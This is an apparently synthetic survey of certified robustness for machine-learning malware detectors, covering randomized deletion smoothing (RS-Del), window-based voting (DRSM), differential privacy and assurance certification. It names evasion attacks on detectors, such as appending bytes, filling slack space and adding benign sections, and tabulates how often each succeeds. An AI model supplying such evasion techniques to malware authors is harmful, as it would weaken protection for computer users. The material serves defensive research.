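# Certifying accuracy, privacy and robustness together in machine-learning malware detectors

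## What a malware detector is asked to guarantee

Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Antivirus products have traditionally looked for it with signatures, which are rules that analysts write by hand to match one known family of malicious programs. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) observed that these rules usually miss a new program even when it does the same thing as an old one, and that millions of new samples turn up every day. Machine learning replaces the rules with a model. A developer labels many programs as malicious or benign and trains the model on them so that it can label new programs.

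People who deploy a malware detector want it to be accurate on ordinary files. They also want it to be robust, so that an attacker cannot change its classification of a malicious file by altering the file, and private, so that it does not reveal its training data or the contents of the computer it runs on.

### How a detector reads a program

Most of this research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers that record details such as the machine type, the size of the code and the address where execution starts. The sections that follow hold code, data, and resources such as icons. A static detector classifies the file without running it. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, note that static detection is undecidable in general (no algorithm can settle every case), but it can give a verdict before the program runs.

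MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues built, takes a file's raw bytes as input, around two million of them for a large file. Its first layer converts each byte to a short vector of learned numbers. Using the byte's value from 0 to 255 directly would imply that byte 65 resembles byte 66 more than byte 200, but the same value can belong to a letter, a machine instruction or an icon, depending on where it sits. Next, 128 filters each score consecutive, non-overlapping 500-byte windows for one learned pattern. The network keeps only the highest score per filter (max-pooling) and computes the verdict from those 128 scores. Averaging would weaken the signal, since a malicious fragment may occupy one small stretch of an otherwise harmless program. After training on 400,000 files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy, which weights malicious and benign files equally, of 88.1% and 89.6%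 on two test sets from different sources. Training on two million files raised those figures to 94.0% and 90.9%.

The other approach is to have an expert choose what information the model receives. EMBER is both a public dataset, originally of 1.1 million Windows programs, and software that turns a program into a fixed-length list of numbers, or features. Five of its eight feature groups come from parsing the file: general facts such as size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and the properties of each section. The other three, which need no parsing, are a count of each byte value, a histogram of how random the bytes look in different stretches of the file, and statistics about readable text. Programs import different numbers of functions, so the software hashes each function's name into one of 1,024 slots to keep the list the same length.

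The first version of Anderson and Roth's vector had 2,351 numbers. The second added the file's data directories, which brought the total to 2,381, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) extended it to 2,568 in *EMBER2024*, but Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) still used a vector of 2,381 numbers in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*.

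The two approaches perform similarly on the same files. Anderson and Roth fitted an ensemble of decision trees to EMBER features with default settings and caught 92.99% of malware while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of benign files; MalConv caught 92.2% at the same limit. Both figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the dataset counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had already flagged it. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal caught at first. In a test using these files, their tree-based detector's precision-recall score (1 is perfect) fell to 0.57, from 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of the drop occurred because malware was much rarer in the harder test, which lowers this score.

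A behaviour-based, or dynamic, detector runs the program and records what it does, usually inside a virtual machine that logs the program's function calls and the network addresses it contacts. Raff and colleagues avoided this approach for MalConv because running every program takes a lot of computing, some malware detects the virtual machine and changes its behaviour, and the virtual machine may not resemble the computer the malware was written for.

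### Why a program is unlike an image

An evasion attack alters a malicious file so that a trained detector calls it benign while the file still works. Researchers developed much of the mathematics for defending against such attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker changes the brightness of pixels by amounts too small to notice and the size of the change measures the attack. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) explain why that measure does not work for programs. Bytes are discrete, so adding 0.07 to one does not give another byte. Inserting a single byte near the start of a file also shifts every later byte by one place, so a position-by-position comparison would show almost the whole file as different. They instead use edit distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another, so a single inserted byte counts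 as 1 however long the file is.

The altered file must also run. This rules out most random edits but still leaves an attacker many options. Raff and colleagues note that the contents of a PE file can sit in nearly any order if the addresses pointing to them are corrected. Giri and colleagues worry about metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's instructions while preserving what it does and can shift its features just far enough to cross the detector's decision boundary. A guarantee that covers every edit up to some number of bytes therefore needlessly includes files that would crash, and it may exclude a working rewrite that changes more bytes.

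A malware author normally gains only by getting a malicious file classified as benign, whereas someone attacking an image classifier might want any wrong answer. Getting a harmless program flagged is a nuisance for its owner and of little use to anyone else. Huang and colleagues therefore adjust the detector's decision threshold to obtain stronger guarantees for malicious files than for benign ones.

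### Measuring accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test files that a detector classifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) tested a newer raw-byte detector on 30,233 files. It correctly classified 16,966 of 17,211 malicious files and 12,769 of 13,022 benign ones, for a clean accuracy of 98.35%. It wrongly flagged the other 253 benign files, for a false positive rate of 1.94%. On the same data, MalConv had a clean accuracy of 95.71% and a false positive rate of 3.56%.

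On a computer with 100,000 harmless programs, a false-positive rate of 1.94% would mean about 1,900 false alarms, and Joyce and colleagues point out that many detection tasks need rates below 0.1%. The 1.94% is also an average, and the rate is much higher for some files. Eljamal and Hendawi's detector wrongly flagged 14.24% of benign files whose bytes look nearly random, as they do in compressed programs.

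None of these figures accounts for an attacker, but a robustness certificate does. For a detector f and a file x, a certificate of radius r is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every file x′ within distance r of x. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof succeeds, though the detector may withstand larger changes. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large.

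Here are ten files and an imaginary detector, with distance in bytes edited.

| File | True label | Verdict | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious | malicious | 200 |
| 2 | malicious | malicious | 140 |
| 3 | malicious | malicious | 90 |
| 4 | malicious | malicious | 30 |
| 5 | malicious | malicious | 0 |
| 6 | malicious | benign | 150 |
| 7 | benign | benign | 300 |
| 8 | benign | benign | 128 |
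| 9 | benign | benign | 60 |
| 10 | benign | malicious | 40 |

The detector classifies eight of the ten files correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. It flags one of the four benign files, a false positive rate of 25%. At a radius of 50 bytes, files 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 count towards certified accuracy, which is 60%. At 128 bytes only files 1, 2, 7 and 8 count, which lowers it to 40%, and at 250 bytes only file 7 does, which lowers it to 10%. File 6 never counts because the detector misclassifies it as benign, and its radius of 150 bytes proves only that changes within that radius won't correct the mistake. Because attackers alter malicious files, one might prefer to count only those. At 128 bytes, two of the six malicious files count.

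Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written industry rules over a sample of programs and found that 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker who can edit 128 bytes could get past most of those rules. Giri and colleagues certify a radius in EMBER features rather than in bytes. A few edited bytes can change many of the EMBER vector's 2,381 numbers at once, so their radius can't be converted directly into a number of bytes.

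Raising certified accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) certifies image classifiers by adding random noise to the input, and the amount of noise controls the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. In slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev makes the broader claim that it is impossible to maximise every desirable attribute of an AI system at once, with the tradeoff between accuracy and adversarial robustness as the leading example.

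### Protecting training records, and limiting inspection

Differential privacy concerns the training records. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) recounts. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

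Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome here is a whole trained model. Leaving δ aside, a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 means that one record can multiply the probability of any set of outcomes by at most about 1.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is a weak limit. The term δ allows for a small probability that the bound fails, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) suggests keeping it below one divided by the number of records. For the 600,000 labelled training files in the original EMBER, that is less than about 0.0000017. The usual way to satisfy the inequality is DP-SGD, a form of training that caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise.

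Differential privacy can protect a single example or everything that a single user contributed, depending on how "one record" is defined. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) distinguishes the two. The difference would matter to a company that supplied thousands of its internal programs to an antivirus vendor.

The inequality applies most directly to membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this by training a second model to recognise how the target's predictions differ between records it was trained on and other records. Let S be the set of trained models for which the attacker would say yes, a given file was in the training data. The chance of a yes when the file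 was present is then at most e^ε times the chance of a yes when it was absent, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who says yes for 1% of absent files can say yes for at most about 2.7% of present ones.

A detector can also leak facts about its training dataset as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a malware classifier trained on execution traces. An attacker might work out from the classifier what testing environment produced the traces, and hiding any one record does not prevent this.

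For the owner of a computer or phone, privacy more often means how much the detector may inspect. A behaviour-based detector that monitors a real device can see network traffic and what the user does on the screen, while a static one may need only the program file. Even static results can compromise privacy if a vendor uploads them, since a list of installed apps reveals something about a person's habits. In *Don't Trust Us*, Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026) treat such collection on Android as a separate risk from leakage through the trained model, and their design addresses only the collection. Their pipeline classifies most apps from the app file and sends the uncertain ones, 6.7% of the test set, to a sandbox that contains no real user data.

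Neither protection guarantees the other. A detector trained with differential privacy could still record everything its user does, and one that reads only program files could still reveal which files it was trained on.

### Two meanings of "certified"

A robustness certificate guarantees that a particular detector's classification of a particular file will stay the same under every change within a given radius, including changes no attacker has yet thought of. It does not cover larger changes. Many certification procedures use random sampling, so their guarantees hold with a stated high probability. Certified accuracy summarises these guarantees over a test set, but each new file still needs its own certificate.

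An assurance certification is an assessor's judgement that a system has a named property. The assessor decides what evidence would support the property, gathers it, and awards a certificate if the evidence meets a threshold. For example, the assessor might run a known attack on 1,000 malicious files and require the detector to still catch at least 90% of them. A detector that catches 950 passes, though a different attack, or a stronger version of the same one, might defeat it on all 1,000. This evidence is weaker than a proof, but the assessor can gather it for properties for which nobody has a theorem, such as whether a detector requests more permissions than it needs.

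The assessor can also accept a proof as evidence, but someone must check that the proof applies to the software. Differential privacy, for instance, is proved for a training procedure, and the proof does not cover a faulty implementation. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) for assessments of this kind.

The researchers who raised the question of certifying a malware detector's accuracy, privacy and robustness together were thinking of assurance certification. They used "privacy" to mean limiting the data and permissions a detector requires, and their privacy test does not measure whether the trained model leaks its training records.

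## Certificates from randomly deleting bytes

A robustness certificate has to cover every altered file within its radius. Huang and colleagues calculate that checking these files one at a time would take more than 10^308 runs of the detector for a radius of 128 bytes. Randomised smoothing needs only a few thousand runs. It turns the original model (the base classifier) into a smoothed classifier, which makes many randomly altered copies of a file, runs the base classifier on each and returns the majority verdict. A small edit to the file can shift the vote by only a limited amount, and the certificate is calculated from that limit. The calculation uses only the base classifier's votes, so the method works for a network of any size or design.

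### Bounding the vote

The vote share of a verdict is the probability that the base classifier gives that verdict to a random copy of the file. With two possible verdicts, the smoothed classifier normally returns the one whose share is above one half. Nobody can compute the share exactly for a real file, because the number of possible copies grows exponentially with the file's length. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate it from a sample:

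1. Make 1,000 random copies of the file, classify each, and take the majority as the verdict.
2. Make 4,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that verdict.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound from the count, meaning a figure that will lie below the true vote share in at least 95% of such samples.
4. Convert the bound into a certified radius, or abstain if the bound is below one half.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the ones that picked the winner would tend to overstate its support.

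Suppose all 4,000 copies agree. If the true share were q, the chance of this would be q^4000, which is below 5% for any q under 0.05^(1/4000), or about 0.99925. The bound is therefore about 0.99925 rather than 1, even though every copy agreed. If 3,960 copies (99%) agree, the bound is about 0.987. For any one file, there is still up to a 5% chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is too large.

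### Gaussian noise

The best-known radius formula is for images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter make each copy by adding an independent random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_low be the lower bound on the winning vote share. If p_low is above one half, the verdict stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

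R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_low).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p_low = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The radius is measured as Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each out of 255.

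The proof uses the base classifier that a given change would hurt most, out of all those that could have produced the observed vote. This classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the change. For a change of length d, its vote share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the base classifier.

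More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25, and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.

The theorem assumes that the input is a fixed-length list of real numbers, with independent and equally strong noise added to each. A program's bytes are discrete, so they don't meet these conditions, and the certificate also wouldn't cover attacks that change the file's length. One could add the noise to the vectors that MalConv learns to represent bytes, but Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that such certificates typically fail to cover edits of any size. Giri and colleagues instead smooth the features extracted from a file.

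### The certificate for deletion

RS-Del, Huang and colleagues' method for raw bytes, makes a copy of a program by deleting each byte independently with probability p and closing the gaps. With p = 0.995, a one-million-byte program shrinks to about 5,000 bytes. The developer has to train the base classifier on such fragments too. The fragments won't run, so the method can't be used with detectors that execute the program.

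An example shows why this gives a certificate. Suppose the original file is ABCD and the altered file is AXCD. Their longest common subsequence, the longest string that can be obtained from both by deleting bytes, is ACD. Deleting B and D from the original leaves AC, and so does deleting X and D from the altered file. The base classifier gives the same verdict on both copies because they are identical. The two files share every copy in which the altered byte has been deleted, and the certificate depends on how common those copies are.

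In general, let x be the original file, x′ the altered file and z their longest common subsequence, and let |x| be the length of x. Let μ be the winning verdict's vote share on x, and μ′ the same verdict's share on x′. A copy of x is a shared copy if every byte of x outside z has been deleted, which happens with probability p^(|x|−|z|). The remaining copies have total probability 1 − p^(|x|−|z|). In the worst case they all receive the winning verdict, so the shared copies contribute at least μ − 1 + p^(|x|−|z|) to μ.

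The altered file produces the same shared copies, but with different probabilities if its length is different. A copy with k surviving bytes has probability p^(|x|−k) · (1−p)^k when it comes from x, and p^(|x′|−k) · (1−p)^k when it comes from x′. The ratio is p^(|x′|−|x|) whatever k is. Assume, again as the worst case, that every other copy of x′ votes against the original verdict. Then

μ′ ≥ p^(|x′|−|x|) · (μ − 1 + p^(|x|−|z|)).

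Suppose the attacker substitutes r bytes. The length stays the same and at least |x| − r bytes remain in common, so μ′ ≥ μ − 1 + p^r. The verdict holds while the right-hand side is at least one half, which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.99, this is log 0.51 / log 0.995, or about 134.3, so the certified radius is 134 bytes. The guaranteed vote share is 0.5009 at 134 substitutions and 0.4983 at 135. If 0.99 were the raw result of a 4,000-copy sample, μ would have to be the lower bound of 0.987, and the radius would be 133.

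The same inequality covers attackers who insert or delete bytes, although the random copies involve only deletion. An inserted byte is deleted from 99.5% of the copies, leaving them as the original file would have produced them. If the attacker only inserts m bytes, z is the whole original file and μ′ ≥ p^m · μ, so with the numbers above the verdict holds for up to 136 insertions. If the attacker only deletes bytes, it holds for up to 780 deletions. (The table of formulas in Huang and colleagues swaps these two cases because they count the edits that turn the altered file back into the original.) A substitution weakens the guarantee most because it removes an original byte and adds a foreign one. The worst case for r edits is therefore r substitutions, so the 134-byte radius holds for any combination of edits.

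Huang and colleagues argue that the random changes need not match the attacker's. The original and modified files only need to produce similar collections of copies. Deleting bytes achieves this and also makes the copies shorter, so classifying them takes less computation.

The derivation also holds when the deleted items are not bytes. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words and word fragments from a text and extends the certificate to more than two classes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deletes examples from a dataset, and its certificate concerns whether an analysis of a neural network's inner workings would still hold after edits to that dataset. For programs, Huang and colleagues also tried deleting whole machine instructions, which they identified with a disassembler. At p = 99.5%, the median certified radius was 137 instructions, with 96.8% clean accuracy. An instruction usually takes up several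 bytes, so this radius can cover more editing than a radius of 137 bytes.

### How far the radius can go

The Gaussian radius has no upper limit, since Φ⁻¹ goes to infinity as the vote share approaches 1, but it grows slowly. Even if every copy agrees, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. The deletion radius is limited to log 0.5 / log p, which it reaches with a perfect vote share. This is the number of bytes for which there is an even chance that a random copy omits all of them. For p = 0.995 the limit is 138 bytes. A unanimous sample of 4,000 copies certifies 137 at 95% confidence, and still does at 99.9%. Taking more copies would add at most one byte.

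Under this majority vote, the radius cannot exceed roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so the only way to get a much larger one is to delete more bytes. For a program of one million bytes, a deletion rate that gives a ceiling of 138 bytes leaves about 5,000 bytes in each copy. A rate that gives a ceiling of 10,000 bytes would leave about 70, and the base classifier would have to tell malware from ordinary software using only those.

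The certificate also concerns the true vote share, which a deployed detector only estimates from a sample of copies. In the example above, the true share after 134 substitutions could be as low as 0.5009, and a vote over 1,000 copies would then fail to return the original verdict nearly half the time. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, where an attacker just inside the radius can force the classifier to abstain. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the vote share stays above one half by some margin. Requiring a share of at least 0.55 would reduce the example's radius from 134 bytes to 115, and the chance of a wrong 1,000-copy vote to below one in a thousand.

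### Accuracy at each deletion rate

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv as the base classifier on two sets of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. For Sleipnir2, they took malicious files from the public repository VirusShare and benign ones from a Windows 7 virtual machine with more than 300 software packages installed. Sleipnir2's test set had 6,905 malicious and 6,999 benign files. VTFeed came from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal in 2020 and had a test set about twice as large. Because VTFeed's terms of use prohibited loading it onto their computing cluster, the researchers tried only two deletion rates on it. They set the false positive rate to 0.5% in every case.

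| Deletion rate p | Clean accuracy, Sleipnir2 | Clean accuracy, VTFeed | Median certified radius (bytes) | Ceiling (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | not tested | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | not tested | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | not tested | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | not tested | 688 | 692 |

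On Sleipnir2, certification reduces accuracy only slightly until p exceeds 99.5%. At that rate, certified accuracy is 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, which is the paper's main result. The median radius is at or just below the ceiling throughout, so for the typical file at p = 99.5%, at most a handful of the 4,000 copies were classified differently from the majority. The radius is still small relative to file size, with a median of 0.06%.

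The results are worse on VTFeed, where accuracy falls by 7 points at p = 97% and by 12 at p = 99%, although the paper's text gives 7 as the largest drop. These rates can certify at most 22 and 68 bytes respectively, so neither can certify 128 bytes for any file, and the 91% figure comes only from Sleipnir2. Huang and colleagues suspect that detection may be easy on these datasets because signals such as file size or byte frequencies survive deletion. Sleipnir2's benign files all came from one machine, which might make them even easier to recognise.

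Huang and colleagues also suggest that accuracy holds up under heavy deletion because the 1,000 copies together cover almost the whole file. They do at p = 99.5%, where about 99% of the bytes appear in at least one copy. At p = 99.9% only about 63% do, which may partly explain why accuracy drops so sharply there.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested deletion independently in *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 detectors on about 600,000 EMBER programs and compared them on about 75,000 others by F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). Deletion lowered MalConv's score from 0.99 to 0.96 and that of another raw-byte network, NGramConv, from 0.98 to 0.93. A third network, BBDnn, rose from 0.97 to 0.98, and a fourth, which had trained badly without smoothing, rose from 0.78 to 0.97. The comparison is slightly uneven because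 the unsmoothed detectors had a fixed false positive rate of 1%, while the smoothed ones used a plain majority vote. Still, it supports the finding that a raw-byte detector can remain fairly accurate when most of a file is deleted.

Both groups also tried masking, an older form of smoothing that replaces bytes with a blank symbol and certifies only against substitutions. In tests by Ponte and colleagues, MalConv scored 0.92 with masking, and BBDnn fell to 0.67. Huang and colleagues found that deletion gave higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius when both were applied to the same fraction of bytes.

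### Favouring malicious files

Lowering the vote threshold gives malware a larger radius without raising p. The smoothed classifier could call a file malicious when 5% of its copies look malicious, rather than half. An attacker then has to make more than 95% of the copies look benign, while a small shift in the vote is enough to flag a benign file. To keep the false positive rate at 0.5%, Huang and colleagues made the base classifier less likely to call a copy malicious.

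On Sleipnir2 with p = 99.5%, a 5% threshold raised the median certified radius of malicious files from 137 bytes to 578 and cut that of benign files from 137 to 10. The detector still missed about 7% of malware. This looks like a good trade for a malware detector, since attackers rarely want a harmless program flagged. Lowering the threshold to 1% raised the median for malicious files only to 582 bytes, and at 0.5% it fell to 506.

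### Files of different lengths

The same deletion rate doesn't suit files of different lengths. At p = 99.5%, a program of 20,000 bytes keeps about 100 bytes, and a program of two million bytes keeps about 10,000. The small program may have too few bytes left for a reliable verdict, while the large one could probably lose more and get a larger radius.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues make the deletion rate depend on the file's length. Their basic version deletes each byte with probability 1 − k/|x|, where |x| is the file's length, so about k bytes remain however long the file is. It also sets a minimum rate so that short files still get a certificate. The varying rate complicates the proof because an attacker who inserts bytes also raises the deletion rate. The original and altered files can both produce the same shortened copy, but the ratio of the probabilities that they do so now depends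 on how many bytes survived. The researchers find the worst case by treating it as a knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited capacity with items of different weights and values.

On four text-classification datasets, the adaptive versions increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lost at most 2 points of clean accuracy. The gains were largest for long inputs. Programs vary greatly in length, so the idea seems well suited to malware, but these experiments covered only text.

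### Results against working attacks

The smoothed classifier may or may not resist edits beyond the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They counted an attack on a file as successful if any of five attempts got the file classified as benign. Attackers with full access could inspect the model's internals, while the others could only submit files and read the scores. Each cell below gives the success rate against ordinary MalConv, then against RS-Del.

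| Attack | Access | Sleipnir2 | VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move code to a new section (Disp) | Full | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Overwrite unused bytes (Slack) | Full | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| Move code to a new section (Disp) | Scores only | 0.8% → 0% | 10.9% → 0% |
| Add sections from benign programs (GAMMA) | Scores only | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |
| Edit the old DOS header (HDOS) | Scores only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
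| Edit other header fields (HField) | Scores only | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |

The header attacks barely worked on the undefended detector, so they are a weak test. Smoothing by deletion clearly helped against moved code, but its effect on the other two attacks depended on the dataset. It made Slack more successful on Sleipnir2 and less successful on VTFeed, and did the reverse for GAMMA. These tests used p = 97% and only 100 copies per vote to save time. At that deletion rate no certificate exceeds 22 bytes, and most of the attacks alter far more than even 128 bytes.

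Huang and colleagues also tested RS-Del on files that had been optimised against ordinary MalConv. Disp and Slack succeeded on fewer than 3% of files, but GAMMA succeeded on 99.6% and 100%. Huang and colleagues suggest that GAMMA adds so much benign material that it overwhelms the malicious signal. Random deletion can't correct for this, because it removes benign and malicious bytes at the same rate, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

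Ponte and colleagues found similar results with attacks that insert or overwrite content. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the detection rate over increasingly large alterations. Deletion lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.14 for MalConv and from 0.79 to 0.61 for BBDnn, but slightly raised it for two networks that had scored close to zero. They attacked the smoothed detectors only with files optimised against other models, because direct attacks would have taken too much computing. Direct attacks might have lowered the scores further.

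### Running cost

Huang and colleagues took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, to certify the Sleipnir2 test set at p = 95% on one graphics processor. Ordinary MalConv classified the same files in five minutes. Certifying VTFeed at p = 97% took 500 hours. Better code could probably eliminate much of this time. When they timed a 1,000-copy vote on a 1 MB file at p = 99%, making the copies took 8.8 seconds on the main processor, while classifying them took 0.04 seconds on the graphics processor.

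A detector on an ordinary laptop may have no graphics processor, and Ponte and colleagues measured speed without one. Their scores imply that MalConv takes about 1.7 seconds per file with deletion, using 100 copies of each file, and roughly 0.02 seconds without deletion. They had shortened the files to fit in memory. They did not measure certified accuracy because 4,000 copies per file required too much computation. Speed explains much of deletion's low place in their overall ranking. Without that criterion, BBDnn with deletion would move from 22nd place to 4th.

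*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a way to compute edit-distance certificates without random copies. The method trains a convolutional text classifier so that one edit can change its output by only a limited amount, then calculates the certified radius from a single run of the classifier. It is about 10,000 times faster than existing methods, but on a dataset of news articles it verified only 38.8% of inputs against one edit and 13.9% against two.

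*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) keeps the deletion certificate for text and adds a proxy that needs less computation. The paper compares this proxy with ordinary smoothing at about 2,000 runs per input. The proxy's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs but can fail for a particular one. This would be a serious weakness in a malware detector if attackers could find the files for which the guarantee fails.

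## Certificates from classifying a file in pieces

Many evasion attacks add or overwrite thousands of bytes in one place, far more than a deletion certificate can cover. A detector can certify against changes of that size by cutting the file into pieces, classifying each piece separately and returning the majority verdict. An altered stretch affects only the pieces it touches. Researchers call this de-randomised smoothing because it keeps the vote from randomised smoothing but drops the random copies. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi designed it to defend image classifiers against attackers who paste a patch over part of a picture. Two groups adapted it to malware detection in 2023.

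### Counting the pieces an attacker can touch

Suppose the detector cuts a file into non-overlapping windows of w bytes. An altered block of L bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈L/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra 1 allows for a block that starts partway through a window. In the worst case, every window it touches had voted for the original verdict and now votes against it. The winning side loses Δ votes and the other side gains Δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Δ. The verdict stands if the original margin was larger than that.

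With eight windows, a block no longer than one window can overlap at most two of them, so the margin must exceed four. A vote of seven to one is enough because it can fall only to five to three, but a vote of six to two could become a tie. If the detector treats ties as malicious, six votes are enough to certify a malicious verdict, while a benign verdict still needs seven. Under the same rule, a unanimous malicious vote certifies a block up to three windows long, which is the most that eight windows can certify.

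A file has few enough windows for the detector to classify them all, so it counts the vote exactly instead of estimating it from a sample. The certificate therefore does not depend on a confidence level, and the detector always returns the same verdict for the same file.

The calculation depends on the altered bytes being next to each other. Five one-byte edits in five different windows could overturn a unanimous vote of eight, although a single altered block three windows long could not. A single byte inserted near the start shifts the contents of every later window, so the basic certificate covers overwriting a block or appending one at the end, but not inserting one in the middle.

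### DRSM

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) used MalConv as the base classifier in *DRSM*. Their detector reads two million bytes, padding shorter files with zeros, and cuts the input into 4 to 24 windows. Their published code trains a separate copy of MalConv for each window position.

They started from a MalConv already trained on EMBER and trained it further on VTFeed and on PACE, a new collection of 31,000 programs from 2022. Half of PACE is malware from VirusShare, and most of the benign half comes from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET. All the test files came from PACE. The newer benign files proved important, because a MalConv trained only on EMBER and VTFeed had 98.9% accuracy on VTFeed but wrongly flagged 12.2% of PACE's benign programs.

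Plain MalConv, trained on all three datasets, had a clean accuracy of 98.61%. The last column below gives the DRSM results at the smallest Δ that covers a block of 240,000 bytes, so the attacker is the same in every row.

| Windows | Window length (bytes, approx.) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, block up to one window | Certified accuracy, block up to 240,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500,000 | 98.18% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
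| 8 | 250,000 | 97.79% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 167,000 | 95.88% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 125,000 | 93.30% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 91.15% | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| 24 | 83,000 | 90.24% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

The highest certified accuracy, 53.97%, is for 24 windows and an attacker limited to about 80,000 bytes. Part of the apparent gain from using more windows arises because the attacker's limit shrinks as windows are added. Against a block of 240,000 bytes, certified accuracy is only 4 points higher with 24 windows than with 8, and clean accuracy is more than 7 points lower, so 8 windows look like the better choice. Against larger blocks, certified accuracy falls to 3.7% at 750,000 bytes with 8 windows and to 2.0% at 880,000 bytes with 24.

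Saha and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to short windows, which are less likely to contain enough malicious content for a stable prediction. Short files are another problem. A program of 300,000 bytes fills only two of eight windows, and the other six contain only zeros, so their votes don't depend on the program. In *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers*, Lee (2025) modified DRSM to make better use of its base classifiers on small files. The new version, DRSM2, had higher clean and certified accuracy than the original.

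### Nine attacks on DRSM

To test DRSM in practice, Saha and colleagues ran nine attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had classified correctly. Every attack had full access to the model except GAMMA, which could only query it. The table shows the share of files classified as benign after each attack.

| Attack | MalConv | 8 windows | 12 windows | 24 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append optimised bytes | 82.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
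| Fill unused space between sections (Slack) | 79.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Extend the old DOS header | 98.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Overwrite most of the DOS header | 49.5% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Overwrite part of the DOS header | 16.5% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Edit other header fields | 26.5% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Move code (Disp) | 89.5% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Rewrite instructions in place (IPR) | 18.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
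| Add sections from benign programs (GAMMA) | 24.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

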